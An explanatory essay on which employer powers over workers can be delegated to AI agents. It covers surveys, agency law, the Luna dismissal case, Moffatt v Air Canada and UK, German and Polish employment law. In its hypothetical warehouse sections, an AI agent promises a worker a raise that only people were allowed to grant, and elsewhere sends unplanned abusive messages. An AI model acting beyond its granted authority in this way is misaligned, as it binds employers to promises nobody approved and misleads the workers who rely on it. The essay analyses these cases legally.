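# Which decisions over workers can be delegated to AI agents, and which must stay with a person

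## What is handed over when an AI agent manages people?

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to do all or part of what managers do. The term developed around digital labour platforms, the companies behind ride-hailing and delivery apps, where a program rather than a supervisor offers each job and rates the person who does it. The practice has since spread to ordinary workplaces. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, found the highest rates in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage.

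Much of this software is simple. A rota program, for example, produces a timetable from opening hours and holidays, then stops. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking several steps and using tools, without a person approving each step. An agent told to keep a warehouse staffed through the night may read the absence records, rewrite the rota, message the people whose shifts have moved, log who failed to turn up and write to them about it. A manager who sets it running has handed over several decisions, and may not notice at the time which ones.

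### The powers of an employer

Someone who takes a job agrees to follow the employer's instructions, within limits. Lawyers call the employer's resulting power to direct, organise, evaluate and discipline workers "managerial prerogative". A contract may fix the place of work, a collective agreement with a union may fix the steps before a dismissal, and statutes on discrimination, safety and working time set further limits. Within those limits, the employer can move a worker from packing to loading without anyone's permission.

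In the order of a working life, an employer's powers run as follows.

1. Recruit: choose whom to interview, reject and hire. Strictly this comes before there is any contract, but it settles who gets in.
2. Assign and direct: say who does which job, how, and how fast.
3. Schedule: fix shifts, breaks and overtime.
4. Monitor: collect information about the worker, such as attendance, speed, location or what was said on a call.
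5. Evaluate: set targets and turn the information into a judgement, often a score.
6. Pay and promote: award bonuses, raises and better jobs.
7. Discipline: warn, suspend or withdraw privileges.
8. Dismiss: end the contract, for conduct, for poor performance or because the job has gone.

Employers can buy software to instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked managers about fifteen kinds of tool in the survey summarised in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Four of them instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules or assigning clients. Seven monitor workers, including their fatigue and the tone of their emails. The last four set targets, reward good work, penalise poor work and keep a leaderboard. The survey has no separate category for hiring or dismissal, so it provides little information about those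 decisions.

An employer's powers to direct, evaluate and discipline workers build on one another. The pace it sets for the work becomes the standard for evaluation, a low score becomes grounds for a warning, and a few warnings become the case for dismissal. When people run each stage, someone may question a mistake made at an earlier one. An AI agent that holds several of these powers can carry the mistake from one stage to the next without anyone questioning it.

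Software also expands some managerial powers. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that these systems can extend managerial power well past what traditional supervision allowed or could sustain. A supervisor can watch a dozen people some of the time, while a scanner log covers everyone continuously. Eurofound found that employees who have strained jobs and whose performance is monitored by a program report more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family than would be expected from either condition alone. This is an association in a survey, and workplaces that are already strained may be the ones that buy monitoring software. Still, an employer who hands monitoring to a machine is probably not handing over the same power that the supervisor had.

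### Task, power and responsibility

Employers delegated management to people long before they could delegate it to software. A company can act only through people. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person or company, the principal, with authority to affect the principal's legal position. When a site manager signs a dismissal letter, the manager is the legal agent, the company is the principal, and the contract that ends is the company's. The "agent" in "AI agent" comes from computer science, where it means roughly a system that takes in information and acts on it. The term doesn't imply legal authority. An AI agent can send a dismissal letter, but whether the letter binds the company depends on the law.

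"Delegate" can mean handing over a task, a power to decide, or responsibility for the result, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. A manager who asks a clerk for a list of everyone who was late five times last month hands over a task. A manager who tells shift supervisors that they may issue first warnings on their own judgement hands over a power to decide. Neither step transfers responsibility for the result. A worker who receives an unjust warning complains against the company, which cannot excuse itself by saying that a supervisor issued it. Some duties, such as safety, are non-delegable, which means the employer may entrust the work to a competent outsider but stays liable if the outsider does it badly.

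When a company delegates a task to software, it tends to hand over power as well. Suppose it asks an AI agent only to prepare dismissals and leaves the decision to a manager. The agent still chooses whose files to prepare and which facts go into them. If the manager receives three files this week, the agent has already settled that everyone else will keep their jobs for now, and its choice of facts shapes how the manager sees the three cases.

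### Three degrees of delegation

A company can delegate any given power to an AI system to three degrees. At the lowest degree, the system makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person decides. At the middle degree, the system decides, and a human reviewer, meaning someone who can change the decision, checks it before or after it takes effect. At the highest degree, the system decides and acts alone.

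*Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026), drawing on reporting by Business Insider, describes a staffing system that gave warehouse managers recommendations, which they kept overriding. The managers thought it missed urgency and moved people away from areas that needed more workers. They found loopholes to add staff hours, and some asked their superiors to switch the staffing controls off. Amazon concluded that the recommendations could not bring the expected benefits if managers did not follow them. This suggests that advice, the lowest degree of delegation, may be unstable. An employer that has paid for good advice has a reason to press its managers to follow it, and the harder it presses, the less the managers decide for themselves.

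An example of the second degree is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where the company Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of staff as an experiment. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One employee had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Most press coverage was simpler, such as the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), which attributes the dismissal to the AI model. Both descriptions are defensible, since Luna chose the outcome and people had the final say. But according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and needed a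 reminder, so people also supplied part of the basis for the decision.

Luna's case also shows that the degree of delegation can differ from one power to another, since the same AI agent sent warnings itself but only proposed the dismissal. The highest degree is not alarming in itself. A program that gives the next parcel to the nearest free worker decides and acts alone thousands of times a day, and few people would want a manager to approve each parcel. Statutes on automated decisions in Europe and some American states base duties on how much a person was involved, which gives employers a motive to describe their systems as mere advisers.

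### An invented warehouse

In a hypothetical case, a company licenses an AI agent from a vendor to run shifts for 2,000 warehouse workers. The agent calculates each worker's weekly score by dividing the items they moved per hour by the number it expected them to move. A worker who scores below 85 per cent gets a warning. After a third warning within three months, a dismissal file goes to a manager.

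| Power | What the AI agent does | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Assign and direct | Gives out tasks and sets the expected pace | Decides and acts alone |
| Schedule | Draws up and changes shifts | Decides and acts alone |
| Monitor | Reads the scanner log | Decides and acts alone |
| Evaluate | Calculates the weekly score | Decides and acts alone |
| Discipline | Issues warnings | Decides and acts alone |
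| Dismiss | Prepares the file for a manager to confirm | Decides subject to a person's check |

Recruitment, pay and promotion stay with people.

Ana, one of the 2,000, hurts her hand. The AI agent's target for her is 100 items an hour and she manages about 70, so her score is 70 per cent for three weeks in a row. She gets three warnings. The AI agent prepares a file, the manager confirms it, and Ana loses her job.

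The arithmetic is right, the warnings follow the rule, and the file accurately reports three warnings. But the file doesn't mention the injury that explains the scores, which no scanner records. A supervisor on the floor might have seen the bandage. To the manager, the three warnings look like separate pieces of evidence, though they all reflect the same injured hand.

It is hard to say where the decision to dismiss Ana was made. The manager confirmed it, but the company had earlier accepted a threshold with no exception for illness, and the vendor had built a system that does not check why a score has dropped. Two facts are left open here because legal rules depend on them: whether Ana told anyone at the company about her hand, and how long the manager spent on the file.

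### How common is this?

EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives the most recent figures, from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll, of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies published on 14 October 2026. Of the firms surveyed, 42 per cent use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to.

Not all of the 42 per cent of surveyed firms that use these systems manage staff with them. The most common use, at 47 per cent, is customer service, which need not involve managing anybody. Monitoring performance and productivity comes to 36 per cent, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling to 30 per cent. EUbusiness presents the 36 per cent as a share of the enterprises interviewed, but *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives all three figures as shares of the companies that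 already use the tools. The second reading must be right, because 47 per cent of firms cannot use the tools for customer service if only 42 per cent use them at all. About 15 per cent of the surveyed firms therefore monitor performance with these systems (36 per cent of 42), and about 13 per cent use them for logistics, planning and scheduling.

Few of the firms report anything like Ana's warehouse. Ninety per cent said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automatic. Forty-nine per cent of the firms do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. However, these are the companies' own descriptions, and a firm could truthfully say that people take the decisions whether its managers investigate each case or confirm whatever the system sends them.

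The OECD's numbers are far higher. Its survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers found that 90 per cent in the United States worked for firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. The OECD notes that its broad definition explains much of this, since it includes tools that don't use AI and software that only collects data about workers. The survey is also older than the Eurobarometer, since the full paper, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, appeared in February 2025.

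Its breakdown by type of tool is more useful than the headline. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 67 per cent tools that monitor them, but only 35 per cent reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23 per cent had tools that reward good performance and 14 per cent tools that penalise poor performance. Firms seem to hand over powers more readily when the consequences for the worker are smaller. The United States is the exception. Adoption there averaged 90 per cent across instruction, monitoring and evaluation, and more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools.

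Workers report less algorithmic management than managers do. Using 2024 data from face-to-face interviews with over 36,600 people, Eurofound found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19 per cent of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and determines the working hours of 10 per cent. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) explains that a worker counts if the program does the job even "to some extent". Part of the gap with the OECD's figures arises because a firm counts as an adopter if it has one tool anywhere, while an employee counts only if the tool affects them and they know about it. The wording of questions also affects the results. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers published by the European Commission (2025), 37 per cent said that employers monitor working hours with AI "and other tools", which could include an electronic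 time clock.

Much more dramatic numbers circulate in the United States. They come from a survey of 1,342 managers that ResumeBuilder.com commissioned in June 2025 and published as *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*. Roughly 60 per cent of the managers relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them, and 20 per cent let it decide without human input often or all the time. Employment lawyers summarised the survey with evident doubt on their blog, Law and the Workplace ("If a recent survey is to be believed").

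This survey deserves little weight. The client is a website for job seekers, which has an interest in alarming them. Respondents were recruited through Pollfish, an online polling platform, so they are not a random sample of American managers. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots, so "relying on AI" could mean anything from asking for a verdict to polishing the wording of an appraisal. The survey's own figures also contradict one of its headline claims, that one in four managers has replaced a subordinate with AI. Of the managers who use AI in managing people, 46 per cent were told to look into a replacement, and 43 per cent of those went through with it. That makes 20 per cent of the AI users, and about 12 per cent of all the managers surveyed. A similar Pollfish survey from July 2026, *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, covered only managers who already use AI at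 work, so its title cannot describe managers in general.

The ResumeBuilder survey makes it plausible that some managers ask a chatbot whom to let go, without their company having planned this or given them instructions. Of the AI users in that survey, 24 per cent had received no training in using it ethically to manage people. The OECD's survey, which is better, found that nearly two-thirds of managers who use algorithmic tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision.

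## Can an AI agent hold an employer's authority?

The managers in the OECD's survey worried most about who is accountable for a wrong decision. Lawyers answered that question for human managers long ago, mostly through agency law. American law and a much-quoted Canadian ruling treat a program as the employer's equipment. Another approach would be to treat AI agents as a new kind of subordinate, with powers that the employer grants and can take back.

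### How a legal agent gets authority

The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a scholarly summary of case law that judges often follow, although it is not legislation. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one person, the agent, must put the interests of another, the principal, before their own. The relationship arises when the principal shows the agent that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees.

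Legal agency requires the principal to have the right to control the agent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Duke University law professor who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, describes a sponsor that paid $8,000 to the operator of a website that published an allegedly defamatory email. The sponsor had no right to control what appeared on the site, so the operator was not its legal agent and the sponsor was not liable.

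A legal agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. For example, if a warehouse company tells a shift supervisor to move people between packing and loading as the work requires, the supervisor has actual authority to move Ana to loading when the work requires it.

Apparent authority protects someone who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that another person may act for the principal. The supposed agent's own assurances don't count. DeMott contrasts two cases. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals. He had authority only to offer pay that depended on each recital's revenue, but he hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The company had to honour those terms, because the singers had no reason to suspect a limit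 that was unheard of in the trade. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an email address at Recovery Express's domain bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for about $115,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The judge reasoned that an email address shows only some association with a company. Otherwise, every employee, even the night watchman, could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

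A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it after learning what happened. The act then counts as authorised from the start. For example, if a supervisor with no power over pay promises a bonus, and head office finds out and pays it, head office has ratified the promise.

### Why a program counts as an instrument

Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes companies and governments, because they can hold rights and owe obligations. Little else is required, so even a child can act as a legal agent and bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the child.

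A computer program cannot hold an employer's authority, because it has no rights or obligations of its own. DeMott classes it with typewriters, calculators and fax machines, as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. Powell, who examines how AI might become a legal person, starts from the same reading of the Restatement. A program also fits the rest of the definition badly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and agency depends on the agent's consent, which means little from something that cannot owe the duties it would be consenting to.

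Under the instrument theory, when the AI agent warns Ana, the company itself has warned her, using a program. Lawyers don't need a rule connecting the warning to the company, as they would if a supervisor had warned her, and the company cannot object that no human read the warning first.

The theory also removes an excuse for employers. They are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not if the employee has gone off on a "frolic", such as leaving the warehouse in the middle of a shift to settle a private quarrel. A program cannot go on a frolic. DeMott says that its malfunction has the same consequences as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither the designer nor the user expected it. If the AI agent starts sending Ana abusive messages that nobody planned, the company cannot argue that the agent had stopped working for it at that moment.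 The company is still not liable for every malfunction, because some claims require proof of carelessness or intent. For those, Ana would have to show that the people who chose, set up or supervised the system acted carelessly or intentionally.

An employer also has no claim against the AI agent itself. A human manager who sells promotions for cash breaches a duty of loyalty, and the company can sue. An AI agent owes no such duty and has no money, so the company can turn only to other people, such as its own staff or the vendor. The vendor is a company and therefore a legal person, and a US federal court has accepted in *Mobley v. Workday* that a vendor can be an employer's legal agent.

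The case for holding an employer responsible for its AI agent does not depend on the agent being as simple as a fax machine. The employer decides whether to use the agent, sets its limits and keeps the savings. If the agent is hard to predict, the employer has more reason to limit it, and the worker is in a worse position to do so. The official commentary to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that US states could adopt, describes an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. It adds that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to match. AI agents that rewrite rotas and decide whom to warn now act autonomously, but the commentary leaves open what courts should do about them.

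### Proposals to treat AI agents as legal agents

Several scholars want to borrow more from agency law, though their proposals differ a good deal in how much they would change. Jonathan Zittrain, for example, has called for taking the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Desai and Riedl (2026) discuss many of these scholars in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* and disagree with most of them.

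*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, makes the fullest case for treating programs as legal agents of their users, so that the rules on authority decide which of a program's acts bind the user. This has some appeal for employers, because a company can limit a supervisor's powers and rely on those limits against anyone who knows of them, and it seems odd to deny it the same protection when it uses software. But ordinary contract law already provides much of that protection. The test is whether the other party could reasonably take the program's message as the company's promise, which is close to the test for apparent authority.

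Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They would hold the people who design and use these systems responsible under objective standards, such as reasonable care. Their proposal addresses a gap in the instrument theory. Suppose an AI agent gives union members the worst shifts because it has found that they complain less about those shifts. If liability depends on whether someone meant to punish the union, the employer may escape it, because the program has no intentions that count in law and the managers didn't know about the pattern. An objective standard would hold the employer to what a careful employer would have foreseen and prevented.

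Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems, such as a user's inability to see what the agent knows. Kolt concedes that the law's usual remedies have no simple equivalent for software. An employer can offer a manager a bonus or threaten to sue, but neither works on a program.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go furthest. They expect artificial general intelligence, meaning software with roughly the full range of human abilities, and would then treat such software much as the law treats humans. The AI agent would become a second person alongside the employer, which it is not under the instrument theory. This could leave workers worse off, because an employer could name the AI agent as the one who wronged Ana, and she would have a claim against something that might own nothing. Vicarious liability could close that gap, since employers already answer for human staff who cannot pay,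 but it would also give employers the frolic defence, which they cannot use now for an AI agent's acts.

Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly, and instead use it as a list of harms to prevent through engineering. To limit an agent's authority, they rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program can request a fixed set of actions from another. A company that doesn't want its AI agent to change anyone's pay can leave it unconnected to the payroll system, which is safer than telling it not to. This works for controlling the agent's actions but is less effective for controlling what it says, because an AI agent with no access to payroll can still write to Ana that her pay will rise.

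They also find that computer science has no developed idea of loyalty, and want developers to train AI agents for it. An earlier, shorter version of the argument, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), identifies a second gap, concerning the third parties an agent deals with. In a workplace, the AI agent's user is the employer and the worker is the third party. A perfectly loyal AI agent would put the company's interests ahead of Ana's whenever the two conflicted. A human manager owes the company the same loyalty, but also has a conscience and legal duties of their own, and can refuse an order. Making AI agents more loyal would therefore help employers more than workers, whose protection has to come from employment law.

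### Does managerial prerogative need a human holder?

Agency law determines whose act an AI agent's order is. A worker might accept that the order is the company's and still argue that an employment contract is a promise to obey only people. *Delegating an Employer's Managerial Prerogative to Artificial Intelligence* (Koczur, 2026) examines this argument for Poland.

Koczur starts from the fact that an employment contract describes the work only in general terms, so the employer must be able to fill in the details with binding instructions. Polish labour law does not regulate how the employer gives these instructions, which can be oral or written and can go to one worker or to hundreds. Since the employer may choose the means and no rule reserves the task for particular people, Koczur concludes that the employer may use AI. He finds support in a 2017 opinion to the EU's Court of Justice about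 the ride-hailing company Uber. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought that Uber's financial incentives and passenger ratings could control drivers at least as effectively as formal orders.

The main obstacle is a remark by Poland's Supreme Court in a judgment of 3 October 2018 (case II UK 275/17). As Koczur reports it, the court thought it important whether an entity exercises managerial power and what authority that entity has. The court said the entity should typically be specifically identified, and found Article 3¹ of the Labour Code helpful on this point, which concerns who may carry out acts in labour-law matters for an employer. Koczur replies that the court gave no convincing reason why the person must be identified and relied on a provision about something else. In his reading, Article 3¹ covers mostly legal transactions, while managing people consists largely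 of practical directions given at every level of a business.

Koczur has the stronger argument on instructions. The court wrote "typically", which allows for exceptions. In another case, the Polish Supreme Court (Sąd Najwyższy) described an employee as someone subordinate to the management of the employing entity, which need not mean a particular boss. It also recognised a looser, "autonomous" subordination, in which the employer sets tasks but does not interfere in how the employee does them. If a worker can be subordinate with hardly any supervision, a human supervisor cannot be essential.

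His distinction also limits his conclusion. Moving Ana from packing to loading is a direction, but ending her contract or changing her agreed pay is a legal transaction. Article 3¹ does apply to legal transactions, and Koczur himself says it refers to a person. His argument is therefore much stronger for an AI agent that runs the shifts than for one that signs dismissals. The court's remark also matters in practice, because a worker who cannot find out who stands behind an order cannot check whether it is genuine. An employer could meet that concern by naming a manager who answers for the AI agent's instructions.

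Koczur's second question is whether anyone can manage people without emotion. He draws on psychology and management research to argue that good managers sense what their staff feel and respond to it. Emotional AI only infers feelings, from signs such as faces, voices or skin conductance, whereas a manager must also respond to them and arouse them in others. He concludes that handing all managerial powers to AI is not viable at present. This part of his case is weaker. Some of his evidence about what computers can do is old, including a 2008 study of their social skills, and AI has changed enormously since. He also shows at most that AI manages badly, which doesn't settle whether its orders bind workers, since a tactless supervisor's instructions bind them as much as a kind one's. And the EU's AI Act, as he notes, prohibits AI that infers workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons,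 so even if emotional AI improved, employers there could not lawfully use much of it.

### Ana refuses an order

Suppose that, before Ana hurts her hand, the warehouse's AI agent messages her to stop packing and unload a lorry. No person has seen the order. She refuses, saying she takes orders only from people. In most European countries an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone, and refusing a lawful and reasonable order can be one. In most of the United States an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so whether she was insubordinate matters less there.

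The worker's objection probably fails. Under the instrument theory, the order is the company's, as it would be if the company had pinned a rota to the wall. Koczur's argument leads to the same result in Poland, though the worker's lawyer could at least cite the 2018 remark and ask whom the company had identified as exercising its power.

Ana's stronger argument is that she could not tell whose order it was. If the message came from an unknown number, she was right to be careful, and the *CSX* ruling suggests that even a company email address proves little. An employer that wants its staff to follow an AI agent's orders has to tell them so, and should say which orders. If the company announced that the system would assign tasks, and the system then told Ana to hand over her phone for inspection, she could reasonably wait until someone confirmed the order. Once the company confirmed it, the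 company could expect her to comply, but it would struggle to punish her for having asked.

Ana can also refuse an unlawful or unsafe order, whoever gives it. Suppose the AI agent orders her to unload after her injury, and she replies, "I can't, my hand is hurt." No person reads the reply. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a message is received once it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. Where that rule applies, Ana has told the company about her hand. Receipt does not prove that any manager knew, and other law decides its consequences, but the company could hardly claim that she never mentioned the injury. When an employer lets an AI agent give orders, workers can therefore put the employer on notice by replying to the agent.

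### The AI agent promises Ana a raise

Now suppose Ana tells the AI agent that another warehouse has offered her more money. It replies that her pay will rise by 5 per cent next month if she stays, and she turns down the other job. The company had allowed only people to make decisions about pay.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with much of this. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person, and two programs can form one with each other even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The Massachusetts General Court's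 *Automated transactions; contracts* closely follows the model text. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted the act, explained in its commentary that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The company therefore cannot escape the contract by saying that no human meant to offer Ana a raise.

This alone does not entitle Ana to the money. The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, for example if a worker receives and answers everything about her shifts through the same system. The Act covers business and commercial affairs, which should include a pay agreement, although the drafters' examples are orders for books and supplies for a carmaker. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, including the rules on mistake. Ana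 must also have given something in return for the promise, and American courts have often accepted staying in a job one is free to leave as enough.

The main question is then what Ana could reasonably believe. Employers do offer raises of 5 per cent to keep someone with a rival offer, so she had no reason to suspect an error. She would lose if the AI agent had promised 500 per cent, because she would then have had every reason to suspect one. She would also lose if she had tricked the agent into making the promise, or had read a notice saying that only the personnel department sets pay. If a human supervisor had made the promise, the court would ask about apparent authority, and these facts would matter in much the same way. The company could not rely on a limit it had kept to itself, just as the record company could not in *Kidd*.

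The Act's special rule on errors doesn't help the company either, because it protects individuals who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's program. If Ana accidentally confirms a shift swap and the system gives her no chance to correct it, she can back out, provided she acts promptly and has not benefited. An employer whose own program made the mistake can rely only on its contract and the general law.

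In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada considered whether an airline was liable for its chatbot's statements. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This contradicted a page it linked to, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

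The ruling applies the instrument theory without naming it, but it has little weight as precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and the airline, represented by one of its employees, did not explain its argument about agents or produce the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt won because the airline had been negligent, so the ruling does not establish that a chatbot's promise is a contract. The airline owed its customer reasonable care and failed to make sure that the chatbot was accurate, and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. A company that had tested its system carefully might have a defence.

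Employees can bring the same kind of claim. The tribunal took its test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision about an employer that misled an applicant in a job interview. The choice of claim would affect what Ana receives. If the AI agent's promise is a contract, the company owes her the 5 per cent. If it is a negligent statement, the company should compensate her as if it had not been made, in which case she would probably be in the other job. If the other warehouse had offered her 8 per cent more, the negligence claim could be worth more than the contract claim, at least until she could find similar work.

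The company's later conduct may settle the matter by itself. If the personnel department learns of the promise and payroll pays Ana the higher rate for several months, the company has accepted the raise, whether or not the AI agent had the power to offer it.

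## Which powers need a person's judgement?

An AI agent's order can bind a worker as the employer's own order and still be a bad use of the employer's power. Some statutes forbid certain solely automated decisions, and judges and arbitrators can also overturn an AI agent's orders using tests they developed for human managers. An AI agent could pass tests that depend on which facts the employer weighed or whether the result was fair, but a test that depends on what somebody believed is harder to pass without a person.

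### Rational decisions: *Braganza*

Renford Braganza, chief engineer on a BP oil tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic in May 2009. His contract provided for a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, the death resulted from his own wilful act. A five-person team investigated for about four months and thought suicide the most likely explanation, but could not rule out an accident. A general manager, Mr Sullivan, accepted the team's report, made no enquiries of his own and refused to pay. Braganza's widow sued for $230,265.

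She won by three votes to two in the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015). The judges reviewed whether BP had formed its opinion properly, not how Braganza died. A party that can decide a question affecting both sides of a contract has a conflict of interest, which is worse when that party is much stronger, as employers usually are. English courts therefore treat such contracts as including a promise to decide rationally and in good faith. Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment, took the content of that promise from judicial review, the procedure courts use to check public authorities. A rational decision-maker considers what is obviously relevant, ignores what is irrelevant, and does not reach a result that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached.

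BP had overlooked relevant matters. Suicide is inherently improbable, so BP needed cogent evidence to find it, and Lady Hale called the team's points "straws in the wind". Braganza had a reason to go on deck, which was to check the weather before a repair. Nobody had asked his wife what his worried emails to her meant. Lady Hale also held that Mr Sullivan should not simply have accepted the team's view, because BP had set up the team to improve its safety systems, not to decide whether to deprive a family of its money.

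An AI agent could pass much of this test. The judges wanted to know what the company had taken into account, and a log of everything the agent read may show that better than a manager's memory. Lady Hale quoted an earlier judgment in which Lord Sumption described rationality as a minimum standard for a person's "mental processes", but this is weak evidence that the reasoning has to be human. He was contrasting the quality of someone's reasoning with the quality of the outcome, and neither judge was considering machines.

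The ruling is more of a problem for a manager who confirms whatever an AI agent proposes. Warehouses keep scanner logs to track how fast goods move. A manager who treats a log as proof that a worker deserves to lose her job, without asking her anything, repeats Mr Sullivan's mistake.

The test does not apply to every decision. Lord Hodge, who agreed with Lady Hale, expected courts to look closely at an employer's findings of fact and much less closely at a discretionary bonus, which rests on a judgement of someone's work. According to *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion*, a review of the later cases by the law firm Burges Salmon, courts concentrate on contracts with an imbalance of power and a conflict of interest. The test mostly does not apply to dismissal itself, because the House of Lords held in *Johnson v Unisys* (2001) that the duty of trust and confidence, on which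 employees rely in cases about discretion, does not govern dismissal. Parliament had already made separate rules on unfair dismissal. An employer can also write a bonus formula into the contract. The AI agent then only does arithmetic, and there is no discretion for a court to review.

### Fair instructions and signed notices in Germany

Section 106 of Germany's Trade Regulation Act allows an employer to decide the content, place and time of work at its "fair discretion", within the limits set by the contract, collective agreements and statutes. The employer must weigh the essential circumstances and take proper account of both sides' interests, including any disability the worker has. If the matter goes to court, the employer must show that it did so. In October 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a property clerk whose employer had ordered him from Dortmund to Berlin, and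 held that a worker need not follow an unfair instruction, even while the courts decide.

German judges look mainly at whether an employer's instruction strikes a fair balance, and much less at how the employer arrived at it. This makes such instructions easier to delegate to an AI agent. If a rota spares a single father the 5 a.m. shift and spreads unpopular weekend shifts evenly, it makes little difference that a program drew it up.

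A supervisor learns in conversation that someone's mother is ill or that a back injury has flared up. An AI agent has this information only if someone has recorded it, and data-protection law gives employers good reasons not to keep files on their workers' families and health. An employer can reduce this problem by letting workers object to a shift without giving full details, and by passing those objections to a person.

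In Germany, a person must sign a notice of dismissal on paper. Section 623 of the Civil Code requires written notice and expressly excludes electronic form, so a dismissal is invalid if an AI agent issues it through an app, or if it arrives by email, by text message or with only a scanned signature. If the signatory is a legal agent of the company, the worker can promptly reject a notice that comes without an original written authority, unless the company had already made the signatory's authority known.

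The rule requires only a signature, so a manager can comply by signing forty notices in ten minutes without reading them. Signing does give the manager a chance to stop, and it tells the worker who signed. Warnings need no particular form, so an AI agent can issue them.

A German employer with a works council, the elected body that represents staff, must also consult it before every dismissal and give its reasons. A dismissal without that consultation is void. The courts require the employer to state the reasons that actually led to its decision, which may be hard if a manager merely approved a file.

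### Whose belief counts? *Burchell*

British employees with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair. In misconduct cases, tribunals start from the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *British Home Stores Ltd v Burchell* (1978), about a shop employee suspected of dishonesty. They ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable. The employer does not have to prove guilt. The appeal judges criticised the original tribunal for demanding the kind of evidence a police prosecutor would need.

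The investigation need not be exhaustive either. In *Stuart v London City Airport Ltd* (2013), summarised by Employment Cases Update, an employer dismissed a man after concluding that he had meant to take goods from an airport shop without paying. The Employment Appeal Tribunal thought the employer should have interviewed more witnesses and checked the CCTV, but the Court of Appeal sided with the employer.

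An AI agent could meet and often exceed these standards of investigation. It could watch all the CCTV footage, put the same questions to every witness and set out the evidence on both sides. The requirement of belief is harder to meet, because a company believes things only through people. In *Orr v Milton Keynes Council* (2011), the Court of Appeal concentrated on what the person appointed to decide knew or ought to have found out. If an AI agent reviews the till records and dismisses a cashier on its own, the company has appointed no person to decide, and nobody believed that the cashier was a thief.

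The employer has two possible replies. The first relies on an older definition, from *Abernethy v Mott, Hay and Anderson* (1974), under which the reason for a dismissal is a set of facts known to the employer, or beliefs it holds, that cause it to dismiss. The employer could say that it knew whatever its system had recorded. This might work for undisputed facts, such as seventeen late arrivals, but it works badly for theft, where the records show missing money and someone has to infer who took it. The second reply is that the managers who set up the system believed that anyone matching a certain pattern is probably stealing. But they held that belief about a pattern before they had heard of this cashier.

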